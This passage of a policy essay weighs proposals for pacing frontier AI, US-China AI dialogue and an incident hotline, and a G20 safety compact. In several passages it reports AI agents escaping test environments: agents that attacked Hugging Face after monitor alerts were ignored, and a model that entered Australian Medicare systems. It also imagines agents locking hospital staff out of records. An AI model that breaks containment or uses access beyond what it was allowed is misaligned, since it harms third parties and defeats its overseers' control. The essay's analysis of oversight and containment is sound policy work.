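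### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists. The number of signatories later passed 1,200.

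The letter's signers asked for less than the headlines suggested. They said the world lacks the means to slow frontier AI deliberately, and asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they didn't ask for a stop or a pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorsed the letter and read it as a request to prepare mechanisms for later use. The signers addressed it to Washington and made no demand of Beijing. They wrote about automated AI research, which bears on cyberattacks only indirectly.

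So many signatures from inside the industry are good evidence that its employees are worried, but weaker evidence about the remedy, because training models doesn't give people special knowledge of treaties. Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, were only partly convinced by the letter's claims. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they accept that AI is moving quickly towards doing AI research by itself, but think it less clear how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. They aren't certain that the benefits of a slowdown outweigh the drawbacks. They still want governments to prepare for one by agreeing on danger thresholds and developing the technology to verify agreements between countries that distrust each other, because otherwise the option won't exist when someone needs it.

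### Amodei's two essays

Amodei used to say that a slowdown was impossible because, as he put it at Davos in January 2026, "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace" (Observer, *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration*, 2026). By September he had partly changed his mind, because AI was doing more and more of the work of building AI and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gave no calculation to support this.

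He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and governments would require this. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need their governments' help because some coordination between competitors is legally difficult. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, especially China's.

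The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out what the co-founder wants from China. He would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and compulsory tests of powerful models, before release, for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment means getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend). A more ambitious agreement might set a "speed limit" on how fast AI systems may improve their successors. He thinks a worldwide pause is unlikely because compliance would be so hard to check. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he would also like a global standards body, though he concedes that giving it "real teeth" would be difficult.

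While the talks go on, he wants the United States to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, block its access to computing power rented in other countries, and act against unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's outputs). He thinks the democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. With a two-year lead, he told ChinaTalk, American companies might spend six months of it making their models safe.

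That arithmetic is much less favorable when the lead is small. On the cyber tests, open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier in 2026. A pause of two or three months would use up at least half of that lead if the leader made no progress during it. In practice the leader would make some progress, and the lead may be larger in other fields, but Amodei's plan works better the further behind China is.

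Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turned mostly to American law. He proposed five principles for legislation, whose details come partly from InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026):

- Companies would assess the risks of models they train or use internally, as well as those they release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out compulsory tests.
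- Evaluators would work inside the companies with employee-like access.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones.
- The authorities could block the training or use of a model whose abilities had passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

Dario Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. On China, he still favors combining safety talks with firm export controls. He welcomed the incident channel that Washington and Beijing had agreed to set up. He also backed the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills in Congress, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

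Amodei only partly agrees with those who think international limits are the only ones that can work. He expects useful results from national law, wants it soon, and treats agreement with China as the hardest step. His principles are still relevant to a treaty because they cover companies' internal use of their models. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

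### The trouble with the messenger and the offer

Critics have questioned whether the head of an AI company should design the restraints. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell its shares to the public. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors who sit inside large banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors matter because the state can impose serious penalties on a bank that ignores them.

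The second essay partly answers this by asking for compulsory rules and a power to block models. Anthropic's conduct since September has been mixed. According to InfoCom, it delayed the main training of its next frontier model from November to January to improve security and alignment, which has a real commercial cost. But it plans to try a waiting period of only 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require at least 60. The company presumably won't go further while its competitors don't have to, which illustrates the advocates' argument for binding rules. The blogger thezvi reports that companies have also been reluctant to give evaluators the same access as employees, to protect trade secrets. A Chinese or American inspector will have a much harder time getting that access than an evaluator the company invited.

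China's reaction to the first essay was hostile. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, recounts that Global Times called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI through technological barriers and preserve American dominance. Some Western readers also thought the tone was self-defeating. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, objects that Amodei implies without evidence that people in China don't care about losing control of AI. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, thinks the controls may be justified but would emphasise them less and start with dangers that both countries recognise.

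Gentler language might help, but the offer is a bigger problem. Amodei wants China to accept limits while the United States keeps its chip controls, so Beijing can't win relief from those controls by agreeing. It would get protection from shared dangers and a slowdown in frontier American AI development that might not last. He argues that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate, but it might equally confirm Beijing's suspicion of containment. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that Beijing can also retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American industry needs. And if a swarm of agents could seize the internet within a year, a treaty that depends on three to five years of building bargaining power would come too late.

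### What the treaty designs would do

Other advocates have gone further than Amodei and described the institutions they want. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, published the full text of an example agreement in November 2025. Its researchers believe that AI, on its present course, is highly likely to cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. They want to delay superintelligence until someone can build it safely.

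A second model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries are diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested a similar authority for superintelligence that could inspect the largest projects, require audits and restrict the use of their systems. The Tokyo-based Toda Peace Institute proposes starting a negotiation at the United Nations General Assembly and giving a new body the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

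*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, describes four possible institutions: a commission to establish scientific consensus, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and a joint laboratory for safety research. Only the standards organisation resembles a system of verified limits.

| Design | What it limits | Who inspects | Who enforces | What members gain |
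|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Computing power used for training, and research towards superintelligence | A coalition led by the US and China, which tracks chips and checks their use | Member governments | Safety from a rival's superintelligence, and continued use of existing AI |
| Agency modelled on the IAEA | Projects above a set level of capability or computing power | International inspectors | Governments acting on the inspectors' findings | Confidence about rivals' projects, and perhaps help with civilian AI |
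| UN body proposed by the Toda Peace Institute | The most dangerous individual systems | The UN with regional organisations and independent assessors | The body itself, through certification | A voice for the countries most at risk |
| Standards organisation in Ho and colleagues | Practices below an agreed standard | Possibly the organisation | Mainly national governments | Common rules, and help in following them |

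MIRI's agreement would do the most to stop more capable hacking models from appearing. It would do little about current ones, since a chip-tracking system would be unlikely to detect the small amount of computing power an attack uses. The halt would still help software owners, who could repair their systems against attackers whose tools had stopped improving, instead of starting again with each new model. But they would also lose the better flaw-finding models they might have had. Which effect is larger depends on whether owners install the repairs.

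An IAEA-style agency could reduce cyber harm more directly if its inspectors checked that test environments are sealed, that thieves can't copy a model's parameters, and that developers stop a test when its alarms go off. Failures of each kind have either happened or are easy to foresee. Much would depend on whether the agency could enter military and intelligence sites. The treaty behind the IAEA's inspections lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, including the United States and China. A similar exemption for AI would let both countries' cyber commands keep their own models, so the agency would mainly address accidents and criminal misuse and do little about attacks by states.

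Countries without frontier developers have nothing to limit, so they would need another reason to join. Under the nuclear bargain, countries that renounced the bomb received access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agency might offer early use of strong models to find flaws in power grids and hospitals. The access partnership that Ho and colleagues described could also serve this purpose.

The Toda Peace Institute's proposed body would have the broadest legitimacy but perhaps the least power over the countries that matter most. The General Assembly generally can't impose binding duties on its members. The Security Council can, but the United States and China each have a veto. A certificate might still matter if governments refused to buy uncertified systems or to let their companies use them. For cyber purposes, this would work best on commercial services and worst on open-weight models,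 which anyone can download without buying.

Compulsory testing before release, as Amodei proposes, is less ambitious than any of these designs but is the measure most closely connected to cyberattacks. If China and the United States both banned the open release of models that failed a cyber test, fewer criminals would get a model they could run without supervision. For this to work, governments would have to act on bad results, and the developer of an open-weight model that failed would have to cancel the release.

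### Power, lost benefits and the states that stay out

A body strong enough to stop a superpower's AI project would itself have great power, and some Americans would rather live with the risk from AI. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb the cost of compliance and shape common standards, while newcomers can't, and that foreign governments might use an AI regime to restrict what Americans may say. Fist and colleagues, who are far more sympathetic to regulation, also worry about a new apparatus that concentrates power in a few companies. MIRI's researchers admit that their proposed agreement would create some openings for authoritarian rule, but they think the risk is smaller than on the present course.

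That comparison rests on their forecast about superintelligence, so readers who doubt the forecast have little reason to accept the comparison. The danger would be smaller under a narrower mandate. Inspectors limited to checking how many operations a training run used, or whether a test environment is sealed, would have no obvious need to examine what a model says about politics. The advantage to large firms is harder to remove. A high threshold would exempt small developers from most of the rules, but it would also exempt a small model that was good at hacking.

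The Blaze also recalls that in 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI, it held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of fake news and spam, and that the model now looks primitive. Repeated false alarms are a fair reason to ask for evidence. But the evidence on cyber risk now goes beyond predictions, since agents have broken into a real company.

Limits would also delay some of AI's benefits. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that their agreement would forgo useful capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They accept this because they think the alternative could kill everyone. Amodei rejects a halt partly because he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He says progress would still seem fast under his plan, and he thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could make them much safer. People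 whose main concern is ransomware may think a worldwide halt gives up too much, since software updates can prevent some ransomware attacks.

A cap on frontier training could work without most countries, because very few have the chips and expertise to exceed it, and members could deny chips to the rest. But it would need both the United States and China, so MIRI puts them at the head of its proposed coalition. Its researchers acknowledge that the United States would have to give up its technological lead, that inspections might expose sensitive information, and that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

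A ban on releasing dangerous open-weight models would be more fragile. One country that hosted the files could supply everyone, including criminals inside the treaty's member states. The members could block downloads and prosecute users, but they would again have to defend their own networks against harm from abroad. As capable models become cheaper to train, more countries will be able to supply them, so the advocates have reason to hurry even if the negotiations look hopeless now.

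## The case for a narrow agreement between Washington and Beijing

Some people who want the United States and China to negotiate propose that the two governments agree on how to warn each other when an AI system causes serious harm across borders, and perhaps share information about safety. They would postpone limits on AI development or leave them out of the talks. Neither side would have to slow down or admit inspectors.

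The argument starts from the risk of an accident that both governments would want to avoid, however badly each wants to win the AI race. Suppose an American company's AI agents stray into the control system of a Chinese port. China's security services see an intrusion coming from American addresses and can't tell whether anyone ordered it. If they decide that Washington did, they may retaliate, and an American government that knows nothing about the agents will see an unprovoked attack. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, has published a Chinese version of the same argument.

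Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it very hard for them to "take aggressive action together". The narrow proposal therefore involves very modest commitments. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing forum modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides benefit in practical ways.

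A channel of this kind would do nothing about an attack that a government had ordered, because that government wouldn't call to admit it.

### From Woodside to Lima

When Xi Jinping met President Joe Biden in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Xi and his foreign minister appeared convinced that the two countries needed an emergency line for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. The leaders told their officials to work on it.

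American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans had sent a large delegation with high hopes, and were disappointed that the Chinese preferred to talk about export controls. The choice of negotiators may explain part of this. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that technology specialists from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, while the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. Diplomats responsible for relations with America could hardly ignore export controls, the largest grievance in those relations. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that several technical and economic agencies supported the Chinese diplomats. It suggests that Beijing saw the talks much as it had seen earlier ones on climate, partly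 as a way to steady the whole relationship, whereas Washington wanted a specialised forum for managing risk.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the Los Angeles Times another explanation. He said Chinese leaders were less preoccupied than Americans with artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, so loss of control seemed abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that Beijing was so uninterested or so unaware of the risks. If Chinese officials thought the danger was theoretical, the incidents of 2026 should have changed their minds, but if they were bargaining, they will probably keep asking for chips.

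In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called the pledge "a breaking of the seal". In the wording the Asia Society gives, the pledge covers only that decision, so a computer could still help to detect a missile launch or sort the options. Press accounts often describe it more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control altogether.

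Sullivan says that he urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but that they didn't seem particularly interested. The Geneva channel lapsed when the administration changed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without an official dialogue on the subject.

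### From Beijing to Washington

Concern about an American AI model brought the two governments back to talks. The Los Angeles Times reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to take over AISI's simulated network, alarmed officials in both capitals, who quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. During the visit, the leaders agreed to hold talks on AI, as a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

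Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. Quartz (2026) reported in July that the talks had slipped to September and that Beijing was still deciding which ministries should attend. Chinese officials wanted technical discussions rather than political ones. Bessent's aim was much harder to achieve than a hotline, since Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open-weight models.

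The governments announced their first concrete result after Xi's visit to Washington in late September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost the same. Both announce a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House called the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised another exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council, the country's cabinet, called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would happen in November.

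The disagreement over the name could cause trouble. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the White House said the leaders had chosen "super intelligence" as the term for the emerging technologies the arrangement covers. An American official could take that to mean only the most advanced systems, while a Chinese official reading "AI incidents" might also expect a call about an older model.

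Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which events would justify using the channel or what each government would tell the other. China's account of the leaders' talks went further by including Xi's statement that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’*. That could include action against criminals, which a warning line alone would not provide. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

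In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the United States wanted the next round of dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the governments to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. He also said nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary listed neither testing nor human control as a subject for the talks.

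### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving SI, and that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's main achievements.

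Beijing's account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, of Xi's general appeal to ensure that AI "remains under human control". The appeal does not mention the armed forces. Xi had used nearly the same words in Washington in September, so they may be his standard wording and not evidence of a new commitment. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says no written statement released after the meeting included the agreement Bessent described.

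The two accounts don't contradict each other, and Xi may well have agreed in conversation. But a promise that exists only in one side's television interview will be hard to invoke later. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would have to decide what makes a military action "major" and how much a person must do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

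The understanding may have little effect on AI cyber risk even if both sides honour it. If an intelligence officer tells an AI agent to break into a power company's network, a human is involved, but the agent may then choose every target and method itself. The officer's government may also regard the whole operation as espionage, well below the level of a major military action.

Press reports of "minimum guardrails" warrant more caution. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) said the leaders had agreed to establish them. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reported that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference on 20 November. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", so long as these didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's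 best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Neither government appears to have published a list of guardrails. The phrase may refer to the human-control understanding, or to rules the leaders hope to write.

It is equally unclear whether officials held the promised November exchange, as no public confirmation seems to have appeared. Officials had expected it around the time of the Shenzhen summit, but two days before the leaders met, neither government had announced a separate date. On the day of the meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that details of the channel were still due in the coming days. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

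Trump and Xi have another chance in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, expects them to address tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. AI could easily get less attention. The most useful result would be a modest one, such as a published procedure for the incident channel.

### How the channel would handle an accident

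Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the channel to deal mainly with incidents that do major physical or economic damage. One of his examples is a hospital that has to close because of an AI cyberattack nobody intended. Such an attack might involve AI agents from an American laboratory locking staff at a Chengdu hospital out of patient records during a test that went wrong.

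The hospital would notice first. Chinese investigators might trace the traffic to a rented server within hours, but the server's address wouldn't identify the attacker. The laboratory might not know that its agents had escaped. OpenAI didn't know for a week after its own agents left Hugging Face's systems. In a milder case, OpenAI said that during an internal exercise in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service, though it found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The September texts set no standard for how laboratories should watch for such escapes or how long they should keep the logs.

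Once the laboratory works out what has happened, it has to tell its own government. Its lawyers may want to wait, since an early admission could help people who sue. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that each country would first need a system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The announcements of the channel don't create that duty or name the office that would take the report. Triolo thinks technical staff at the existing AI safety institutes or at new regulators could do this work.

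The two governments have published no threshold for when an incident justifies a call, and experts differ on where it should fall. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in the other country. Chan's examples involve serious harm. Under Triolo's threshold, Washington could warn Beijing while the agents were still looking around the hospital's network, but it might also have to call about dozens of trivial break-ins a year. If Washington waited for serious harm, it would not call until the hospital had already closed. A sensible compromise would be to send technical staff a regular report on minor intrusions and reserve urgent calls for incidents involving hospitals, power, water, banks and military systems. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says news of an incident in nuclear command systems or similarly critical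 infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly.

The American official who makes the call can say a good deal without giving away secrets. The hospital's engineers would need the addresses the agents used, the accounts they took over, the machines they changed and the time the laboratory shut the agents down, but not the model's parameters, its instructions or the design of the test. If nobody has repaired the software flaw that let the agents in, the hospital also needs to know about it, but Chinese intelligence could then use it against every American hospital with the same software. Washington could ask the software's maker to prepare a fix and send that instead, but this would take longer. No published rule specifies what a warning must contain or how the receiver may use it.

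Beijing then has to decide whether to believe the story, since a spy agency that had been caught would also say it was an accident. Chinese investigators could compare the American list of machines and times with the hospital's own logs, and check whether the intrusion stopped when the laboratory said it had. The account would be more convincing if it included details they hadn't yet found, because an agency hiding an operation would have little reason to reveal access that nobody had noticed. But accurate logs can't establish intent, as someone could have ordered the attack and kept perfect records. Beijing would have to judge intent partly from the choice of target and partly from how Washington had behaved in earlier, smaller cases.

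Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and cited by EconoTimes, argues that the United States and China have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond. The governments haven't said who would staff the line, whether the receiver should hold off retaliation while it checks, or whether either side may publicise the call. Washington would be less willing to call if it feared Beijing might announce that an American company had shut down a Chinese hospital.

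The Chinese side may need to make the first call, because a hospital's failure is obvious within minutes, while a laboratory may take days to find its stray agents. The channel should therefore let a government ask "Is this yours?" as well as give warnings. To give a useful answer, American officials would need to get reliable replies from every large laboratory within hours. They would also need a way to handle questions about operations by their own spies. If Washington always admitted accidents but stayed silent about deliberate operations, Beijing would soon learn what silence meant. Both governments will therefore probably keep some of their answers vague, which will make the channel less reassuring.

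### What rivals could safely discuss

A warning line works better if the people on it already use the same terms. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis arrives. The two governments would have to work out what they can discuss without helping each other build better weapons.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, judges subjects by whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. Shared protocols and research on ways to verify claims about AI systems seemed suitable to them. Both can be useful to a government that has very little trust in the other side. A verification method has to work when each party suspects the other of cheating,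 so its designers benefit from having a rival look for flaws.

The incident channel is probably the safest place to start on cyber risk. Officials could agree on what to call different kinds of incident, how to grade their severity and what details a warning should include. They could also run exercises involving a fictional hospital.

Containment is nearly as safe to discuss. Engineers could talk about how to seal a test environment, which activity should set off an alarm, and who should have authority to stop a test. Each country gains when the other's laboratories do this well, because an agent that escapes in one country is a danger to networks in the other. They would have to keep the discussion general, since details of a particular laboratory's defences would help someone break into it.

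Testing, which Bessent wants to discuss, carries more risk. Sharing a test's general method reveals little, but the tasks may contain working attacks, and a developer could use them to train a model to hack. Sharing results on unreleased models would reveal how far ahead a country was. The governments could avoid both problems by separately testing an open-weight model that each can already download, such as Kimi K3, and comparing how they measured it. They would learn whether their scores meant the same thing without sending any secret model abroad.

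Washington and Beijing should not share new techniques for finding software flaws or ways of getting around a model's safeguards unless they have a specific emergency to fix, because much of this knowledge would immediately help an attacker. Chan told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could hold back even that.

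### Whether talks buy time or leak secrets

American critics can cite past dealings with China. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing says it is behind, asks for allowances and gets them. Washington came to believe that China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama administration's cybersecurity talks with China had put American companies at a disadvantage. Remler wants any AI diplomacy to have "clear-eyed expectations" and to rest on American interests.

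This is a good argument against trading chips for promises. It is much weaker against an incident channel, which doesn't slow American developers and so can't give China time to catch up. The danger would be Beijing making its cooperation on accidents depend on relief from export controls, but Washington could then refuse and lose only the channel. After the November chip rule, Chinese officials, for their part, could reasonably suspect that friendly talk about safety was meant to make containment easier to accept.

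Talks could also waste time, because a government that looks busy after announcing a dialogue may feel less pressure to regulate its own laboratories. But the channel can't work well without domestic rules that require American and Chinese companies to report incidents. Legislators could insist on those rules without waiting for the next summit.

The fear of leaks is justified too. Even a truthful warning reveals what a country's models can do and how quickly its monitors noticed the incident. A hostile government could also send false enquiries to find out which of its own intrusions the other had detected. Careful officials can reduce these risks by sharing only what the victim needs and declining to answer some questions. Triolo told VOA that whether the channel lasts would depend on how the governments protect sensitive information. Some secrecy will still be lost, but that seems worth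 accepting to avoid retaliation against the wrong party.

A harder objection is that the channel may be closed when it is needed. Godek and Elmgren cite the maritime talks, but Beijing cancelled those in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. The AI dialogue has already collapsed once, because of an American election. Regular contact between technical staff might survive a quarrel better than a forum that depends on good relations between the two presidents, although Beijing could stop that contact too.

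Official attitudes in Washington are another obstacle. Bessent told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the operators of GTG-1002 used Claude, also an American model. A government that expects all the danger to come from abroad has little reason to build the system it would need to report its own companies' accidents.

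The channel would also link only two capitals. Australia, whose health service an American company's model entered, would have no place on it.

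## The case for starting with other states and a wider coalition

Supporters of starting without the United States and China want middle powers, such as Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Japan, to agree on shared safety standards first and then bring in the two largest AI powers. Australia could join such an agreement. If other countries wait for the United States and China, either one can delay protection for everyone, whereas a smaller group could start testing models and exchanging warnings immediately.

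The group's bargaining power would come partly from the customers in its member countries. American AI companies want to sell to European hospitals and Japanese banks, and their government wants them to succeed. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thinks the administration has an added incentive to keep other countries within the American technology ecosystem, according to Outlook Business' *US Pushes G20 To Hold Back On New AI Regulation*. A buyer who could use a free Chinese model instead can ask for concessions such as tests before release. Once a company has built a system for reporting incidents to Brussels and Tokyo, it may find it cheaper to use the same system everywhere.

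Britain also has the AI Security Institute (AISI), the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models (Cavanaugh and Singer, *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, 2026). Its annual budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million its American counterpart receives (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). After AISI published its first Mythos results, Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said many other countries were keen to learn from its work (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). But AISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers, who could withdraw if its standards became inconvenient or if Washington told them to.

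Some supporters put more weight on legitimacy. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* argues that rules on data and safety shape markets "as much as silicon and compute", and that the United States may end up following rules that others wrote. It discusses the G20's 2025 summit in Johannesburg, where leaders adopted a declaration covering AI even though the United States did not attend. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) reports that the AI passages of 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 never mention a race or rivalry. This is weak evidence of cooperation, because diplomats usually keep quarrels out of communiqués, and the United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips during those years.

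### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham had been offering Britain as an "honest broker" on AI since September, citing its ties with the European Union, the United States and China, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November 2026 he told MPs that he would seek a Manchester Compact during Britain's year in the chair of the G20, whose members are 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four safeguards, each of which leaves a good deal open:

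- People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. The government hasn't said who must be watching, or when they must stop a test. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and staff let the testing continue.
- Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. It isn't clear which incidents count, or whether an American company would report to its own government, to the victim's, or to both.
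- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. Someone would have to choose the experts and decide whether they could examine models that a company uses only internally.
- AI should benefit the public and stay out of the hands of "bad actors". Taken strictly, this would prevent the open release of models with strong hacking skills, but Burnham has not proposed a ban.

None of the four mentions armed forces or intelligence agencies, so the compact may not affect cyber operations by states at all.

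AISI is due to publish technical standards before the G20's Miami summit. They might specify how to run a cyber test or grade an incident, so that scores from London and Seoul could be compared. According to the Greek news site enikos.gr, which summarised a Politico report, Andrew Strait, who worked at AISI until August, expects something short of finished standards, which he thinks would take years. Some people in the British government imagine starting with standards that AI companies could largely police themselves, followed by a formal global agreement, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. The first stage should be much easier to negotiate, but it would leave the checking to the companies whose own monitoring failed in 2026.

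The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham has acknowledged the world can't wait for the Manchester summit in November 2027. But the G20's calendar is hard to speed up. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate at the G20 for British prime ministers, told Politico that he expected something very general in Miami, such as a speech by Burnham, with detailed talks in 2027. Officials tend to settle the outline of a summit agreement in meetings between December and March. A Labour MP complained to Politico that neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what Britain wanted.

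The largest gap concerns membership. The government wants a regulatory "coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). But the G20, which includes the United States and China, works by consensus, so a compact for the whole group can be no stricter than its most reluctant member allows. A coalition of willing countries could go further, but it might include neither the United States nor China, whose companies build the strongest models. Burnham will eventually have to choose between a G20 compact and a smaller coalition, or start with a strict agreement among a few countries and a vague one among all twenty-one G20 members.

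Burnham's allies take Gordon Brown as a model, because he used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash. But Brown had American support, and every large economy had just suffered the same crisis. The Financial Stability Board, created at his summit, still relies on national authorities to put its recommendations into law. A similar body for AI could be useful if governments wanted to follow its advice.

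Companies have readily endorsed non-binding principles. On 4 December, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon attended King Charles's launch of the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace. One of them is that developers and deployers share responsibility for "foreseeable harms". The National notes that the principles aren't meant to shape future regulation.

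### Washington's campaign against new AI bodies

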